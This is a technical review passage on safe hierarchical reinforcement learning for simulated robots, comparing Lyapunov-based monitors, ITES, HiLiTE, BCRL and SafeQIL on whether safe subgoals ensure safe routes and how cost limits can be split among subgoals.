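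## Whether safe subgoals are enough for a safe route

A manager that checks only whether a subgoal is safe can still send the worker through hazards. On the grid, (2,1) is clear, but two of the three shortest routes to it cross hazards. If a manager could make every route safe by choosing its subgoals well, the worker would need no penalties or filters of its own, and designers could train one fast worker and reuse it everywhere, as CoSHRL does with its unconstrained worker. Two research groups have measured how much unsafe routes to safe subgoals matter for simulated robots. One, at Purdue University, trained a worker without information about hazards and limited how far it could stray. The other, which developed ITES, trained both levels to avoid hazards, then removed safety from each level in turn.

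### How far a worker can stray

*HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) gives the example of a sweeping robot that has to reach its charger without hitting any cats. The planned path avoids the cats, but a worker trained by trial and error may stray from it and hit one.

They limit the swing with a Lyapunov function, a standard tool for showing that a system settles down. The function V takes the robot's state relative to its target, with 0 standing for a robot that has settled there, and it has to meet three conditions:

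- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x
- V(x′) < V(x), where x′ is the state one step after x

Because V keeps falling, a robot that starts in the set of states where V is below some number C can never leave it. This set is called the region of attraction.

Suppose V is the squared distance to the target plus the squared speed. A robot 3 m from its target and moving at 4 m/s has V = 9 + 16 = 25. It can never get more than 5 m from the target, because the squared distance alone would then exceed 25. If it were at rest in the same spot, V would be 9 and it couldn't get more than 3 m away. The region therefore accounts for speed, which a map of safe positions leaves out.

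In HiSaRL, a neural network learns V from recorded steps, so the method doesn't need the robot's equations of motion. The planner rejects any waypoint whose region contains an obstacle, and neighbouring regions overlap. The robot heads for the next waypoint as long as it is inside the region around that waypoint or the previous one. If it leaves the previous region without entering the next, the system makes the previous waypoint its target again, so the robot heads back.

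To test this, Xiong and colleagues added noise designed to push the robot off course. The robot would hit a cat if it strayed 30 cm from the plan. When the noise affected only the worker's reading of the state, the robot stayed within 15 cm of the plan. The first collision under this kind of attack came when the noise was at its largest, affected 60% of steps and also corrupted the input to V.

### Moving the target at every step

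The same group extended the idea to more complex robots in *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022). They train the worker and V together, so the worker also learns to choose actions that lower V. The worker trains in an empty space and earns reward only for getting closer to its target.

When the robot is in use, a planner first finds a path of waypoints that avoids the hazards. A monitor then resets the worker's target at every step:

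1. It lists candidate targets along the line from one waypoint to the next.
2. For each candidate, it calculates V from the robot's current state and looks up the radius of a circle around the candidate that should contain every position the robot could pass through.
3. It discards candidates whose circles touch a hazard.
4. It picks the remaining candidate with the largest circle, because small circles make the robot move slowly.

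The table of radii doesn't depend on the map, so the designer can compute it once. If the table doesn't list the exact value of V, the monitor uses the next larger value, which is the more cautious choice.

The monitor still limits the route through the command, since it changes only the worker's target, while a safety layer would change the worker's actions. But the monitor checks everywhere the worker might go on the way to that target, which is a much stricter test than checking whether the waypoint is clear.

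### Collision-free waypoints with and without the monitor

Xiong and colleagues tested four simulated robots: a simple sweeper, a robot that moves like a point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot. The maps had 8, 32 or 128 hazard zones, depending on the difficulty level. The map area grew in proportion, so hazard density stayed the same and the harder levels mainly required longer trips. A run ended as soon as the robot entered a hazard.

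For comparison, they trained one worker with a penalty for entering hazards and another with CPO, the constrained algorithm from Tetteh and Fleming's tests. Both could sense the eight nearest hazards, and each ran with and without the planner's waypoints. The table gives the results for the four-legged robot over 100 runs. Each cell shows the share of runs that entered a hazard, then the share that reached the goal.

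| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised worker | 44%, 44% | 4%, 0% | 9%, 0% |
| Penalised worker with waypoints | 18%, 77% | 35%, 41% | 44%, 10% |
| CPO worker | 9%, 0% | 6%, 0% | 9%, 0% |
| CPO worker with waypoints | 36%, 4% | 53%, 0% | 59%, 0% |
| Monitored worker with waypoints | 5%, 95% | 4%, 96% | 8%, 92% |

At level 1, adding collision-free waypoints to the CPO worker raised its violation rate from 9% to 36%. Across all four robots and three levels, waypoints raised the violation rate in 11 of 12 cases for the CPO workers and in 8 of 12 for the penalised workers. But they cut the penalised point robot's violation rate at level 1 from 66% to 8%.

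Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to exposure, since a robot that follows waypoints may visit more places before it reaches the goal and so pass more hazards. Another likely reason is that an overly cautious worker won't set out for a distant goal but will move when its target is close. Measuring the distance each robot travelled would help separate these explanations. The robots still ran into hazards even though the waypoints avoided them and the workers had been trained to avoid them too. Neither level accounted for how closely the worker would follow the path.

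With the monitor, every robot reached the goal in at least 92% of runs at every level and entered a hazard in at most 8%. The two percentages add up to 100 in all 12 cases, so no monitored robot ran out of time. This matters because a monitor that keeps moving the target could easily leave a robot stuck.

The monitored robots usually took longer. At level 3, the four-legged robot averaged 880 steps, compared with 505 for the penalised worker with waypoints. But these averages cover only successful runs, and the penalised worker succeeded in one run in ten, so the comparison probably exaggerates the delay. The monitored car, however, was slightly faster than the penalised car with waypoints at every level.

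### How much of the credit belongs to the monitor

The monitored worker also learned faster and more steadily than workers trained by two standard algorithms in the same empty space. The main comparison doesn't include this worker following the waypoints without the monitor, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the monitor. The slides for the earlier HiSaRL paper, by Xiong and colleagues, do compare a plan-following worker with and without protection. In 1,000 simulations of each of four tasks, including sweeping and changing lanes, the protected worker had significantly fewer violations.

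The monitor's guarantee also depends on V falling at every step, which a learned function can't ensure. For the four-legged robot, 2.4% of sampled steps broke one of the conditions. At that rate, a successful level 3 run would include about 21 such steps. Most of them did no harm, since the robot entered a hazard in 8% of runs. However, the low violation rate is an experimental result that doesn't follow from the theory.

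The Purdue method apparently did much worse in another group's test. Gorbov and Panov developed SG-Safe, which uses subgoals to help a constrained policy explore, much as SPEIS does, and compared it with a planner called Lyapunov-RRT, apparently the Purdue method, on the simulated driving benchmark POLAMP. Lyapunov-RRT had full information about the obstacles but reached the goal in 34% of runs and collided in 51%. SG-Safe could observe only part of its surroundings but reached the goal in 90% of runs and collided in 3%.

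Researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so this gap may overstate the problem. But the gap also has a plausible cause. Xiong and colleagues note that a planner may propose a U-turn too sharp for a vehicle to follow. Their own car's independently driven wheels let it turn in very little space, which a vehicle that steers like an ordinary car can't do.

### When a safe plan is enough

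If a designer can prove how far the worker may stray from a plan, the planner can leave that much room. In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) plan a trajectory with a simplified model of the robot and use a learned controller to follow it. They measure the gap between the robot and the plan with a quantity V, which must fall whenever it is 1 or more. If V starts at or below 1, it therefore stays there.

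After each round of training, a solver searches for any combination of gap, planned movement and disturbance that breaks this rule. The counterexamples go into the training data, and the process repeats until the solver finds none. The planner then keeps its trajectory at least as far from every limit as the robot can stray from the plan. If a corridor is 2 m wide and the robot can stray by 0.3 m, the plan has to stay within the middle 1.4 m.

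A safe plan is then enough, as long as the equations of motion are right and the disturbances stay within the assumed range. However, this planner specifies where the robot should be at every moment. A manager that commands a state 20 steps away doesn't specify the positions in between, so there is nothing to measure the gap from. To use the same proof, the manager would have to supply a path along with the subgoal, which would remove much of the worker's freedom.

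Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety imperfect tracking can cost. They train the upper policy in a simplified simulator where the robot takes on each commanded state instantly. For a drone, the policy chooses the thrust and commands a tilt. In the full system, a lower-level controller has to produce that tilt, and there is a delay. If the policy's chance of leaving the safe set is at most δ in the simplified simulator, its chance of staying safe throughout a run of the full system is at least

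1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

Here e₀ is the initial tracking error, and D is the limit on the total change in the commands over the run. α is the largest fraction of the error that can remain after each step, β is how much error a change in the command can add, and L is how strongly a tracking error affects the drone's movement.

If δ = 0.05, L = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.2, D = 1 and there is no initial error, the last term is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.04, so the drone stays safe with probability at least 91%. The guarantee falls to 75% with a slower controller (α = 0.9), or with the same controller if the commands change five times as much. If they change 25 times as much, the bound is negative and the theorem provides no guarantee.

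The guarantee could therefore become too weak to be useful when a manager issues many different subgoals on a long trip, even if the manager's policy is perfectly safe in the simplified simulator. The theorem covers the worst case, so the risk may be much lower than it allows. But the theorem still shows that the safety of a command depends on the controller that carries it out. Rabiei and colleagues found the same dependence in their drone simulations.

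### ITES trains both levels

The Purdue monitor needs to know where the hazards are. Gorbov and colleagues designed ITES for agents that have to find out. In its ant mazes, the ant senses its own position, joints and velocities but not the walls. ITES has four components for safety:

- A cost model learns to classify states as safe or hazardous from the ant's experience.
- An extra term in the manager's training loss penalises subgoals that the cost model classifies as hazardous.
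- A cost critic estimates the longer-term cost of the manager's choices.
- A world model predicts what happens when the worker acts. The worker imagines its next steps towards the subgoal and learns to avoid those that the cost model marks as hazardous.

On the grid, the cost model would reject (3,0) as a subgoal but accept (2,1). If the worker then planned to go right twice and then up, the imagined steps would include (1,0) and (2,0), and training would push the worker towards the clear route. The cost critic could also teach the manager to avoid (2,1), but the manager would then give up a good destination, as it would if it learned from task reward.

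The manager can't reliably choose safe subgoals unless the cost model is accurate. After 30,000 steps of initial exploration, the model identified 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become reliable. Until then, the manager may often send the ant to unsafe places.

The table gives ITES's results on three long tasks, averaged over five training runs. The first two tasks are mazes, where each step too close to a wall adds 1 to the cost. In the third, a robot arm pushes an object to a target, and each step the object spends in a hazardous area adds 1 to the cost.

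| Task | Reached the goal | Mean cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 88% | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 25 |
| W-shaped maze | 35% | 183 ± 16.5 | 200 |
| Arm pushing an object | 42% | 12.8 ± 0.9 | 25 |

All three means are within the limits. But if the ±17.3 on the first is the standard deviation across the five training runs, at least one of those runs must have finished over the limit, because five costs between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 can't have a standard deviation above about 13.6. The result for the arm is much more consistent.

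In the W-shaped maze, the limit is loose. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so with a mean cost of 183, the ant spent more than a third of its time too close to a wall. Meeting this limit shows that ITES can satisfy a constraint, but few people would call the resulting route safe.

### Low cost without movement

Some methods without a manager had lower costs than ITES. In the C-shaped maze, the CUP algorithm had a mean cost of 6.8, and SafeDreamer, which also uses a world model, had 13, but neither ever reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues found that such methods kept their costs low mainly by staying still. The four-legged CPO worker showed the same pattern at level 1, where it entered a hazard in 9% of runs and ran out of time in the other 91%.

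Reading the success rate alongside the cost helps, but two separate averages can still mislead. Suppose half of an agent's runs reach the goal at a cost of 40 each, and the other half stand still at no cost. The agent has a 50% success rate, and its mean cost of 20 is under a limit of 25, yet no run reaches the goal within that limit. The Purdue experiments avoid this problem by ending each run at the first hazard, so every run that reaches the goal is free of violations. Gorbov and colleagues address it with a "constraint-compliant success rate", which combines the two requirements, and report that ITES did substantially better on this measure in the long tasks.

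A less extreme case is harder to judge. On a shorter driving task, SafeDreamer had no cost and earned a reward of 6.6, while ITES earned 18.3 at a cost of 21.7. Gorbov and colleagues consider SafeDreamer overcautious because the cost limit was 40. That's right if the designer finds a cost of 40 acceptable. But if the limit is just a benchmark's default setting, some designers might prefer SafeDreamer's slower driving.

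### Removing safety from one level

Gorbov and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether safe subgoals are enough. In the C-shaped maze, they compared the full ITES method with one version that had safety only in the manager and another that had it only in the worker.

In this maze, having the manager choose safe subgoals reduced the safety cost substantially but didn't make the routes safe. Adding safety to the worker as well reduced the cost further and made it more consistent. Gorbov and colleagues attribute the greater variation under the manager alone to violations on the way to safe subgoals.

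The maze's layout probably makes it easier for the manager to keep the ant safe through its choice of subgoals. The hazards are strips along the walls, so subgoals in the middle of a corridor will usually have safe routes between them. The manager also issues a new subgoal every 20 steps, which leaves the ant little time to wander. If there were a small hazard in the middle of the corridor, between two safe subgoals, safety would depend more on the worker's training. Because the cost depends only on position, the maze can't be used to test for dangerous acceleration on the way to a safe subgoal.

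The manager also makes the worker's own safety training more effective. On a short navigation task, Gorbov and colleagues trained a worker with imagined steps but no manager, and it had a much higher safety cost than ITES. Without nearby subgoals, its ten-step forecasts ended well short of the goal.

Results from road traffic also suggest that both levels matter. When Ahmad and colleagues randomly switched off HMARL-CBF's road-boundary conditions half the time, success rates fell in every environment, and fell most where vehicles' paths crossed. Replacing the learned manager with a random choice of skills also lowered success rates in every environment. But success rates alone don't show how much of these declines came from unsafe driving.

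### An experiment to separate the levels

The Purdue and ITES experiments both show that the route to a safe subgoal can be unsafe. In the most extreme case, the penalised car at level 3 followed collision-free waypoints and still entered a hazard in 98 of 100 runs. Both experiments also show that better targets can prevent much of the harm. They don't settle whether the worker has to learn about hazards at all. The Purdue worker never did, but its monitor, unlike an ordinary manager, had the exact position of every hazard and could change the target at every step.

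An experiment could test whether safe subgoals are enough by combining two kinds of manager with two kinds of worker. One manager would check only whether a subgoal is safe, and the other would also predict the worker's route to it. One worker would ignore hazards, and the other would learn to avoid them. All four combinations would use the same training budget and maps, and the score would be the share of runs that reach the goal without exceeding the safety limit. If the manager that predicts routes does equally well with either worker, subgoals chosen this way are enough, and training the worker to avoid hazards adds nothing.

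Whether safe subgoals are enough for a safe route probably depends on how far apart the subgoals are. If the manager chooses a new subgoal at every step, it has almost complete control over the route, and the worker's training should matter little. If the subgoals are 50 steps apart, the manager has to predict a long route from a single command. Repeating the experiment at several distances would show when the worker begins to need its own safety training.

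The hazards in both studies were fixed zones in a simulator, which suit a manager that commands positions. A speed limit would be a harder test. The manager might still enforce it indirectly, because the Purdue robots slowed down when the monitor gave them targets with small circles. A fragile object that the robot can push would be harder still, because the manager would have to predict what the robot does to the object as well as where the robot goes.

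## Whether one limit can be divided among many subgoals

A limit on damage, risk or energy usually covers a whole task, while the worker deals with one subgoal at a time. If the manager could give each subgoal a share of the limit, the worker could plan within that share and ignore the rest of the task. The difficulty is choosing the shares before anyone knows how much of the limit each subgoal will use.

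### How small risks add up

Suppose a trip has 20 subgoals and each carries a 1% chance of a violation. If the violations are independent, the chance of a trip without any is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A worker that is 99% safe on every subgoal therefore breaks the limit on about 18% of trips.

A designer can also start from the total and work down. Boole's inequality states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to replace one limit ξ on the risk of any violation with separate limits γ that satisfy

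γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ ≤ ξ

If the total risk limit is 1% over 20 subgoals, an even split allows each subgoal a 0.05% risk. This split keeps the total within 1% even if the violations are related, but it can then be far too cautious. For example, if one faulty sensor causes all the violations, they happen on the same trips, so each subgoal could have a 1% risk and the total would still be 1%.

Expected costs are simpler, because averages add up exactly whether or not the costs are related. If the shares sum to 25 and the worker's expected cost on each subgoal stays within its share, the expected total stays within 25. (A limit on the worst runs is harder to divide, which is why Lu and colleagues had their planner combine whole cost distributions.)

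### One expensive subgoal

Dividing a limit of 25 evenly among 50 subgoals allows 0.5 each. Suppose the best plan has one subgoal that crosses a narrow passage and uses 5, while each of the other 49 uses 0.1. The total is 9.9, well within the limit, but the even split rules out the plan because the passage uses ten times its share. Raising every share to 5 would permit the passage, but it would also permit a total of 250. To give only that subgoal a large share, the manager has to identify which one crosses the passage.

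Engineers who plan robot motion have worked on this problem since 2008, when Ono and Williams introduced "risk allocation". *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats risk as a scarce resource and optimises the shares to minimise the plan's objective function. One algorithm repeatedly moves risk from parts of the plan that don't need their full share to parts that use all of theirs. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), splitting a 3% failure limit evenly produced a plan whose true risk was far below 3%, while reallocating the shares brought the true risk close to the limit. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) moves unused risk to the waypoints that exceed their share. Reallocation would also work for the plan with the narrow passage, since the 49 easy subgoals leave 19.6 unused and the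 passage needs only 4.5 more.

These planners need to estimate the risk at each waypoint before the robot moves, and they can calculate it from a model of the robot and the disturbances that affect it. A learning manager has to estimate costs from the worker's past trips. Those costs may also depend on how the limit is divided, because a worker with a larger share may take a more dangerous shortcut.

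In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a safety filter recalculates the limit before each step. It divides the remaining budget evenly among the steps left, then tightens the limit further in dense or changing traffic. If the proposed action would exceed the limit, the filter substitutes a safer one. In four driving simulations, adding the filter to a driving policy cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. This comparison doesn't show how much the changing limit improves on a fixed one.

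Recalculating helps little with the narrow passage. If the rule is applied to subgoals instead of steps, the share starts at 0.5. If the passage is the 30th subgoal, the robot has used 2.9 by the time it gets there and has 22.1 left for 21 subgoals, or about 1.05 each. The share reaches the 5 it needs only if the passage is among the last four subgoals. Before that, the rule reserves part of the limit for later subgoals that won't need it.

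### The case for keeping the limit whole

Pankayaraj and Varakantham considered having the manager issue a cost limit with every subgoal but rejected the idea for three reasons. Cost is usually a continuous number, so there are infinitely many pairs of subgoals and limits to learn. A worker rewarded for getting close to its subgoal may stop short of it to stay within the limit. The overall limit is also hard to divide without making the shares too strict or too loose.

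The second problem is that the worker can stop short of a subgoal, because the distance reward gives credit for getting close. If the last cell before the subgoal costs 1 and the worker's share of the limit is 0.5, the worker can walk up to that cell and wait there, one unit from the subgoal. It earns most of the available reward and stays within its share, but the manager's plan stalls.

Their method, HiLiTE, leaves the limit with the manager. The worker tries to keep costs down but has no limit of its own. At each decision, the manager uses two learned estimates. The backward estimate B is the expected cost of all subgoals up to and including the current one, and the forward estimate F is the expected cost from the current subgoal to the end. Both include the current subgoal's cost c, so the manager subtracts it once and requires

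B + F − c ≤ d

Suppose the limit d is 25, the earlier subgoals have a total cost of 8 on average, the current one has a cost of 5, and the rest should have a total cost of 10. Then B is 8 + 5 = 13, F is 5 + 10 = 15, and the overall total is 13 + 15 − 5 = 23, which is within the limit. If the current subgoal had a cost of 9 instead, the total would be 27, so the manager would have to choose another. The check limits only the total, so it would allow the narrow passage at any point on the trip.

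The backward estimate comes from work by Satija, Amortila and Pineau on agents without a hierarchy. It can be trained on ordinary forward runs because an agent that returns to its starting conditions after each episode visits each state as often in the reversed record as in the forward one. Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that this still holds for a manager whose subgoals last different numbers of steps, provided every subgoal eventually ends.

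However, B is an average over all the ways of reaching a state. If half the runs arrive with a cost of 0 and half with a cost of 16, the average is 8, and the manager makes the same choice for both groups. In the example above, the first group finishes with a total cost of 15 and the second with 31. HiLiTE therefore limits the average cost, as an ordinary CMDP does. A counter of each run's actual cost so far would distinguish the two groups.

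The worker receives reward only on arrival, so it gains nothing by stopping one cell short. It maximises its expected reward minus λ times its expected cost, which brings back the problem of choosing λ. With a reward of 1 on arrival and no discounting, a worker facing the passage with a cost of 5 does better by staying put if λ is above 0.2. The worker is also equally cautious whether the manager has 20 or 1 left of the cost limit, so it may take a long detour even when the short route would fit easily within the remaining limit.

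### HiLiTE on three small maps

Pankayaraj and Varakantham compared HiLiTE with a hierarchical agent that had no limit and with two constrained, non-hierarchical agents, one using the original backward estimates and the other using Lyapunov functions. Each visit to a hazard counted as 10 toward the limit.

In Four Rooms, a short path to the goal led through many pits, and the limit of 30 allowed three visits to a pit. Neither constrained agent met the limit. HiLiTE learned a roundabout path that avoided most pits, and it earned as much reward as the agent without a limit.

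Grid was a longer task. The agent earned 5,000 for collecting a key before reaching the goal and only 1,000 for reaching the goal without it. All the constrained methods stayed within the cost limits of 60 and 90, but HiLiTE earned much more reward than the other two, almost matching the unlimited agent. It did about equally well with three and seven intermediate subgoals.

Puddle had continuous positions and a long safe route around the water. The agent with the original backward estimates failed to reach the goal. The Lyapunov agent did well at first by breaking the limit, then stopped reaching the goal as it learned to comply. HiLiTE earned more reward and kept its cost below 20. (The paper's text gives the limit as 20, but its graphs are labelled 30.)

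These results are good evidence that a manager can enforce an undivided limit, at least with a handful of subgoals that the designer has placed on the map. They are weaker evidence against dividing the limit, because the experiments didn't include a manager that assigned a budget to each subgoal. The two constrained methods used for comparison also had no subgoals, so part of HiLiTE's advantage probably comes from the hierarchy. With 50 subgoals instead of seven, the forward estimate would also have to extend much further ahead.

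### Dividing money and steps

Budgets pass down a hierarchy successfully when the price of each action is known. Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*, planned five years of sewer flushing for a municipality in Ontario. The total budget was $500,000, and spending had to be between $95,000 and $105,000 each year. An upper policy sets the year's budget and reserves at least the minimum for each later year. A lower policy gives every sewer district a priority score. An optimiser then solves a knapsack problem to choose the districts that give the greatest weighted improvement within the year's budget.

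The largest district corresponds to the narrow passage because it costs $103,930 to flush. Under a strict limit of $100,000 a year, it could never be flushed, but the best plan flushes it in the first and fourth years and still costs $498,925 in total.

Fard and Yuan compared their system with deep Q-learning, which chose from a list of every affordable combination of districts. The table shows the average sewer condition, from 1 (pristine) to 5 (failure).

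| Districts | Affordable combinations per year | Deep Q-learning | Divided budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.474 | 1.472 |
| 15 | 364 | 1.663 | 1.537 |
| 20 | 7,448 | 1.813 | 1.538 |

For 10 districts, the optimum is 1.469. The divided system never found it in 100 training runs, but 86 runs arrived at one other plan, which scored 1.4691 and cost about $3,400 less. Both methods could choose only affordable actions, so the growing gap between them shows that the hierarchy made learning easier rather than improving control of spending. The upper policy's choices were also narrow, since each year's budget could vary by only 5% either way.

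The knapsack step works because flushing costs $3 per unit of length and every length is known before any money is spent. A robot about to cross a wet floor has no comparable advance figure for how much of its safety limit the crossing will use.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) divides a budget of steps among subgoals. Its manager, LMTA, selects a subgoal and then decides how many of the remaining steps to allot to it. The worker acts until it finishes the subgoal or uses up those steps. The subgoals are learned codes rather than states to reach, and a code may stand for something like a profitable part of a map.

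Searching over every pair of subgoal and budget could involve too many options, so LMTA searches only over the subgoals, and a separate policy picks the budget afterwards. With 10 subgoals and 50 possible budgets, the search would consider 10 options at each decision instead of 500.

Wang and colleagues also tested budgets that depend on the subgoal. For planning routes through a network of 500 places, this raised the average reward from 17.0 to 22.8. For spreading influence through a social network, the average reward rose from 309.5 to 314.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Matching budgets to subgoals therefore seems to matter most when some subgoals need much more effort than others, as on a trip with a narrow passage.

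The limit is easy to enforce because each step uses exactly one unit, and the system can stop the worker when none are left. But it doesn't limit the harm done in those steps, so a worker with ten steps can still break ten vases.

### Telling the worker how much is left

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) presents BCRL, which trains a policy that takes the remaining budget as an input. BCRL has no manager, but its policy could serve as a worker that takes short cuts when the budget is ample and safer routes when it runs low. For each state and action, BCRL first learns the lowest expected use of the budget that any policy could achieve from there to the end of the task. It then permits an action only if that amount fits within the remaining budget. A robot may enter the narrow passage whenever it has enough budget left for the passage and the safest way to finish.

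BCRL learns from recorded runs and doesn't need a separate run for every budget. For each recorded step, the algorithm draws a random budget large enough to permit the action and trains the policy as if that had been the budget. Hindsight relabelling similarly reuses one run for many goals. This similarity suggests that infinitely many possible budgets are no more of an obstacle than the infinitely many positions that goal-conditioned workers already handle.

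Random costs are harder to deal with. Suppose the robot has 3 left of its cost limit and must go through a door. Half the time the floor beyond is dry and finishing costs nothing, and half the time it is wet and finishing costs at least 4. The least expected cost is 2, so BCRL permits the robot to go through. If the floor is wet, the robot still has 3 left but needs at least 4, so no action is permitted.

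Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by changing how the budget is updated. Without discounting, their rule is

new budget = least cost from the new state + (old budget − least expected cost of the action)

The part in brackets is the robot's slack, here 3 − 2 = 1. The new budget is therefore 1 on a dry floor and 5 on a wet one. The two budgets average 3, so the limit holds on average, but a robot that meets a wet floor may incur a cost of up to 5. When nothing is random, the rule simply subtracts each cost from the budget as it occurs, and the limit holds on every run if the estimates are right.

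On a small grid where the best possible policy could be calculated, BCRL matched it without randomness and earned slightly less reward with it. Across 38 tasks from three groups of standard benchmarks, its average cost was between 57% and 81% of the limit. After training on records of ships in the Singapore Strait, BCRL reached the destination in 88% of trials, compared with 73% for the next-best method. It came too close to other ships at a rate of 0.26, which was lower than the human crews' 0.30 but slightly higher than the next-best method's 0.23. The remaining two methods had rates of 0.11 and 0.17, but they reached the destination in only 0% and 23% of trials.

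BCRL needs recordings with labelled costs and an accurate estimate of the least cost still to come. If that estimate is too low, the policy can enter states it can't leave without exceeding the limit. A worker under a manager can estimate the cost only as far as its subgoal, so the manager would have to reserve enough of the limit for later subgoals. It could do this with a forward estimate like HiLiTE's.

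An agent may exceed its budget even when costs are exact. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told language-model agents after every turn how many steps, tokens or software calls they had left. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger of two untrained models completed only 37% of its tasks within budget. Training with penalties for exceeding the budget helped a lot, including on budgets the agents hadn't seen, but no method kept every run within its budget. A fixed penalty for any overrun generally produced the best compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. Withholding the reward instead averaged 3.3 points below.

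Lamb and colleagues also warn against enforcing an average over many budgets, because a policy can exceed the small budgets and compensate by staying well under the large ones. Suppose a manager gives half its subgoals a budget of 1 and the other half a budget of 9. A worker that uses 4 on each subgoal stays below the average budget of 5 but exceeds every budget of 1. Two of the methods Lamb and colleagues tested avoid this by learning a separate penalty for each budget used in training.

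### When the cost comes after the action

A system can know in advance how much money or how many steps an action will use, and it can refuse the next purchase or stop the worker when the budget is gone. Often it can neither predict physical harm nor prevent it by stopping. A robot may learn how dangerous a wet floor is only by falling, and if its budget runs out halfway across, stopping there may be no safer than going on. Tomashevskiy's guarantee has the same weakness, since it assumes that the filter can estimate beforehand how much of the budget an action will use and always has an alternative that fits within what remains.

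A manager could divide a battery's charge among subgoals, keep some in reserve and take back whatever the worker doesn't use. This is possible because the robot can read its battery after every step and estimate fairly well from past trips how much the next one will use. A limit on time spent near a wall could be divided the same way if the robot can sense the wall before it gets there.

When harm is harder to predict, a designer can penalize it instead of dividing the limit into shares. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL*, use one policy to assign chargers to buses and another to set the charging power. Both must prevent the batteries from running down, and each has its own Lagrange multiplier to weight the penalty, so the designer doesn't have to divide the risk between the levels. With a penalty, a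 worker can cause 5 units of harm at the narrow passage and 0.1 elsewhere without a set allowance for either. But a penalty doesn't cap the total harm on any one trip, so the manager still has to track it.

A limit is hardest to divide when accidents are rare, because each subgoal's share becomes too small to check. If a total risk of 1% is divided equally among 20 subgoals, each subgoal's share is 0.05%, or one violation in 2,000 attempts. A worker with four times that violation rate would still complete 100 attempts at a subgoal without a violation about 82% of the time.

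## Whether the harms can be named beforehand

In most experiments so far, the researchers supplied the cost, such as a penalty for each step too close to a wall, or the user listed what to avoid. Without that information, CoSHRL's planner would treat every route as harmless, and a safety layer would not block any action.

Some methods require the designer to specify less about the harms beforehand. Safe-CRL learns from the fact that a run has failed, and impact penalties discourage change in general. A designer can also try to infer the missing limits from how people already do the task safely, or rely on a model that has learned about common dangers from text and images.

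### Learning limits from safe demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses records of people doing a task safely to infer limits that would explain their behaviour. On the grid with three hazard cells, a person who takes the detour from (0,0) to (4,0) walks six steps instead of four, so there must be something to avoid on the straight route. But one hazard cell would explain the detour as well as three would, and these methods usually look for the smallest set of limits that fits the records. If they marked only (1,0), a worker going from (2,1) to (4,0) could still cross (3,0).

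Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, avoid this problem by not inferring limits at all. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate the probability p that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones. The reward for a step is then

p × r + (1 − p) × log p

where r is the task reward. If r is 1, a step in a familiar state with p = 0.9 is worth 0.89. At p = 0.5 it is worth 0.15, and at p = 0.1 it is worth −1.97.

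SafeQIL also limits the Q-function's estimates in unfamiliar states. If an estimate is higher than the one for the most similar demonstrated state, training lowers it. Actions that lead back to familiar states still score better than actions that lead further away, so the agent can learn to recover after straying.

The detour passes through all seven clear cells on the grid, so the unfamiliar cells are exactly the hazards. If only (2,0) were hazardous, the same demonstration would make (1,0) and (3,0) look dangerous too, because SafeQIL can't distinguish a cell the person avoided from one the person had no reason to enter. This is a serious limitation for a worker, since a manager may send it anywhere and a record of one trip contains little information about others. The advantage is that nobody has to think of the harm in advance. For example, if the state includes speed and the people in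 the records never ran, running will look suspicious.

### Forty demonstrations per task

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks by steering simulated robots with a keyboard. SafeQIL received the task reward but not the cost, which the demonstrators kept at zero. The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on, and with VICRL, which does infer limits. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

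| Task | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 27.5, 49 | 21.9, 63 | 5.3, 34 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8, 392 | 26.3, 5 | 27.1, 29 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5, 299 | −14.1, 35 | −3.8, 70 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5, 245 | −9.1, 56 | −0.6, 57 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 92% lower than SAC's but stayed well above the human demonstrators' cost of zero. The demonstrators also earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, so safety alone doesn't explain its low reward there. VICRL did best on the circling task, where the limit is a simple boundary. Among scattered obstacles, its cost was no lower than an unconstrained agent's.

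Penalizing unfamiliar states seems to help. Without that penalty, SafeQIL's cost on the first task rose from 34 to 45, close to SAC's 49.

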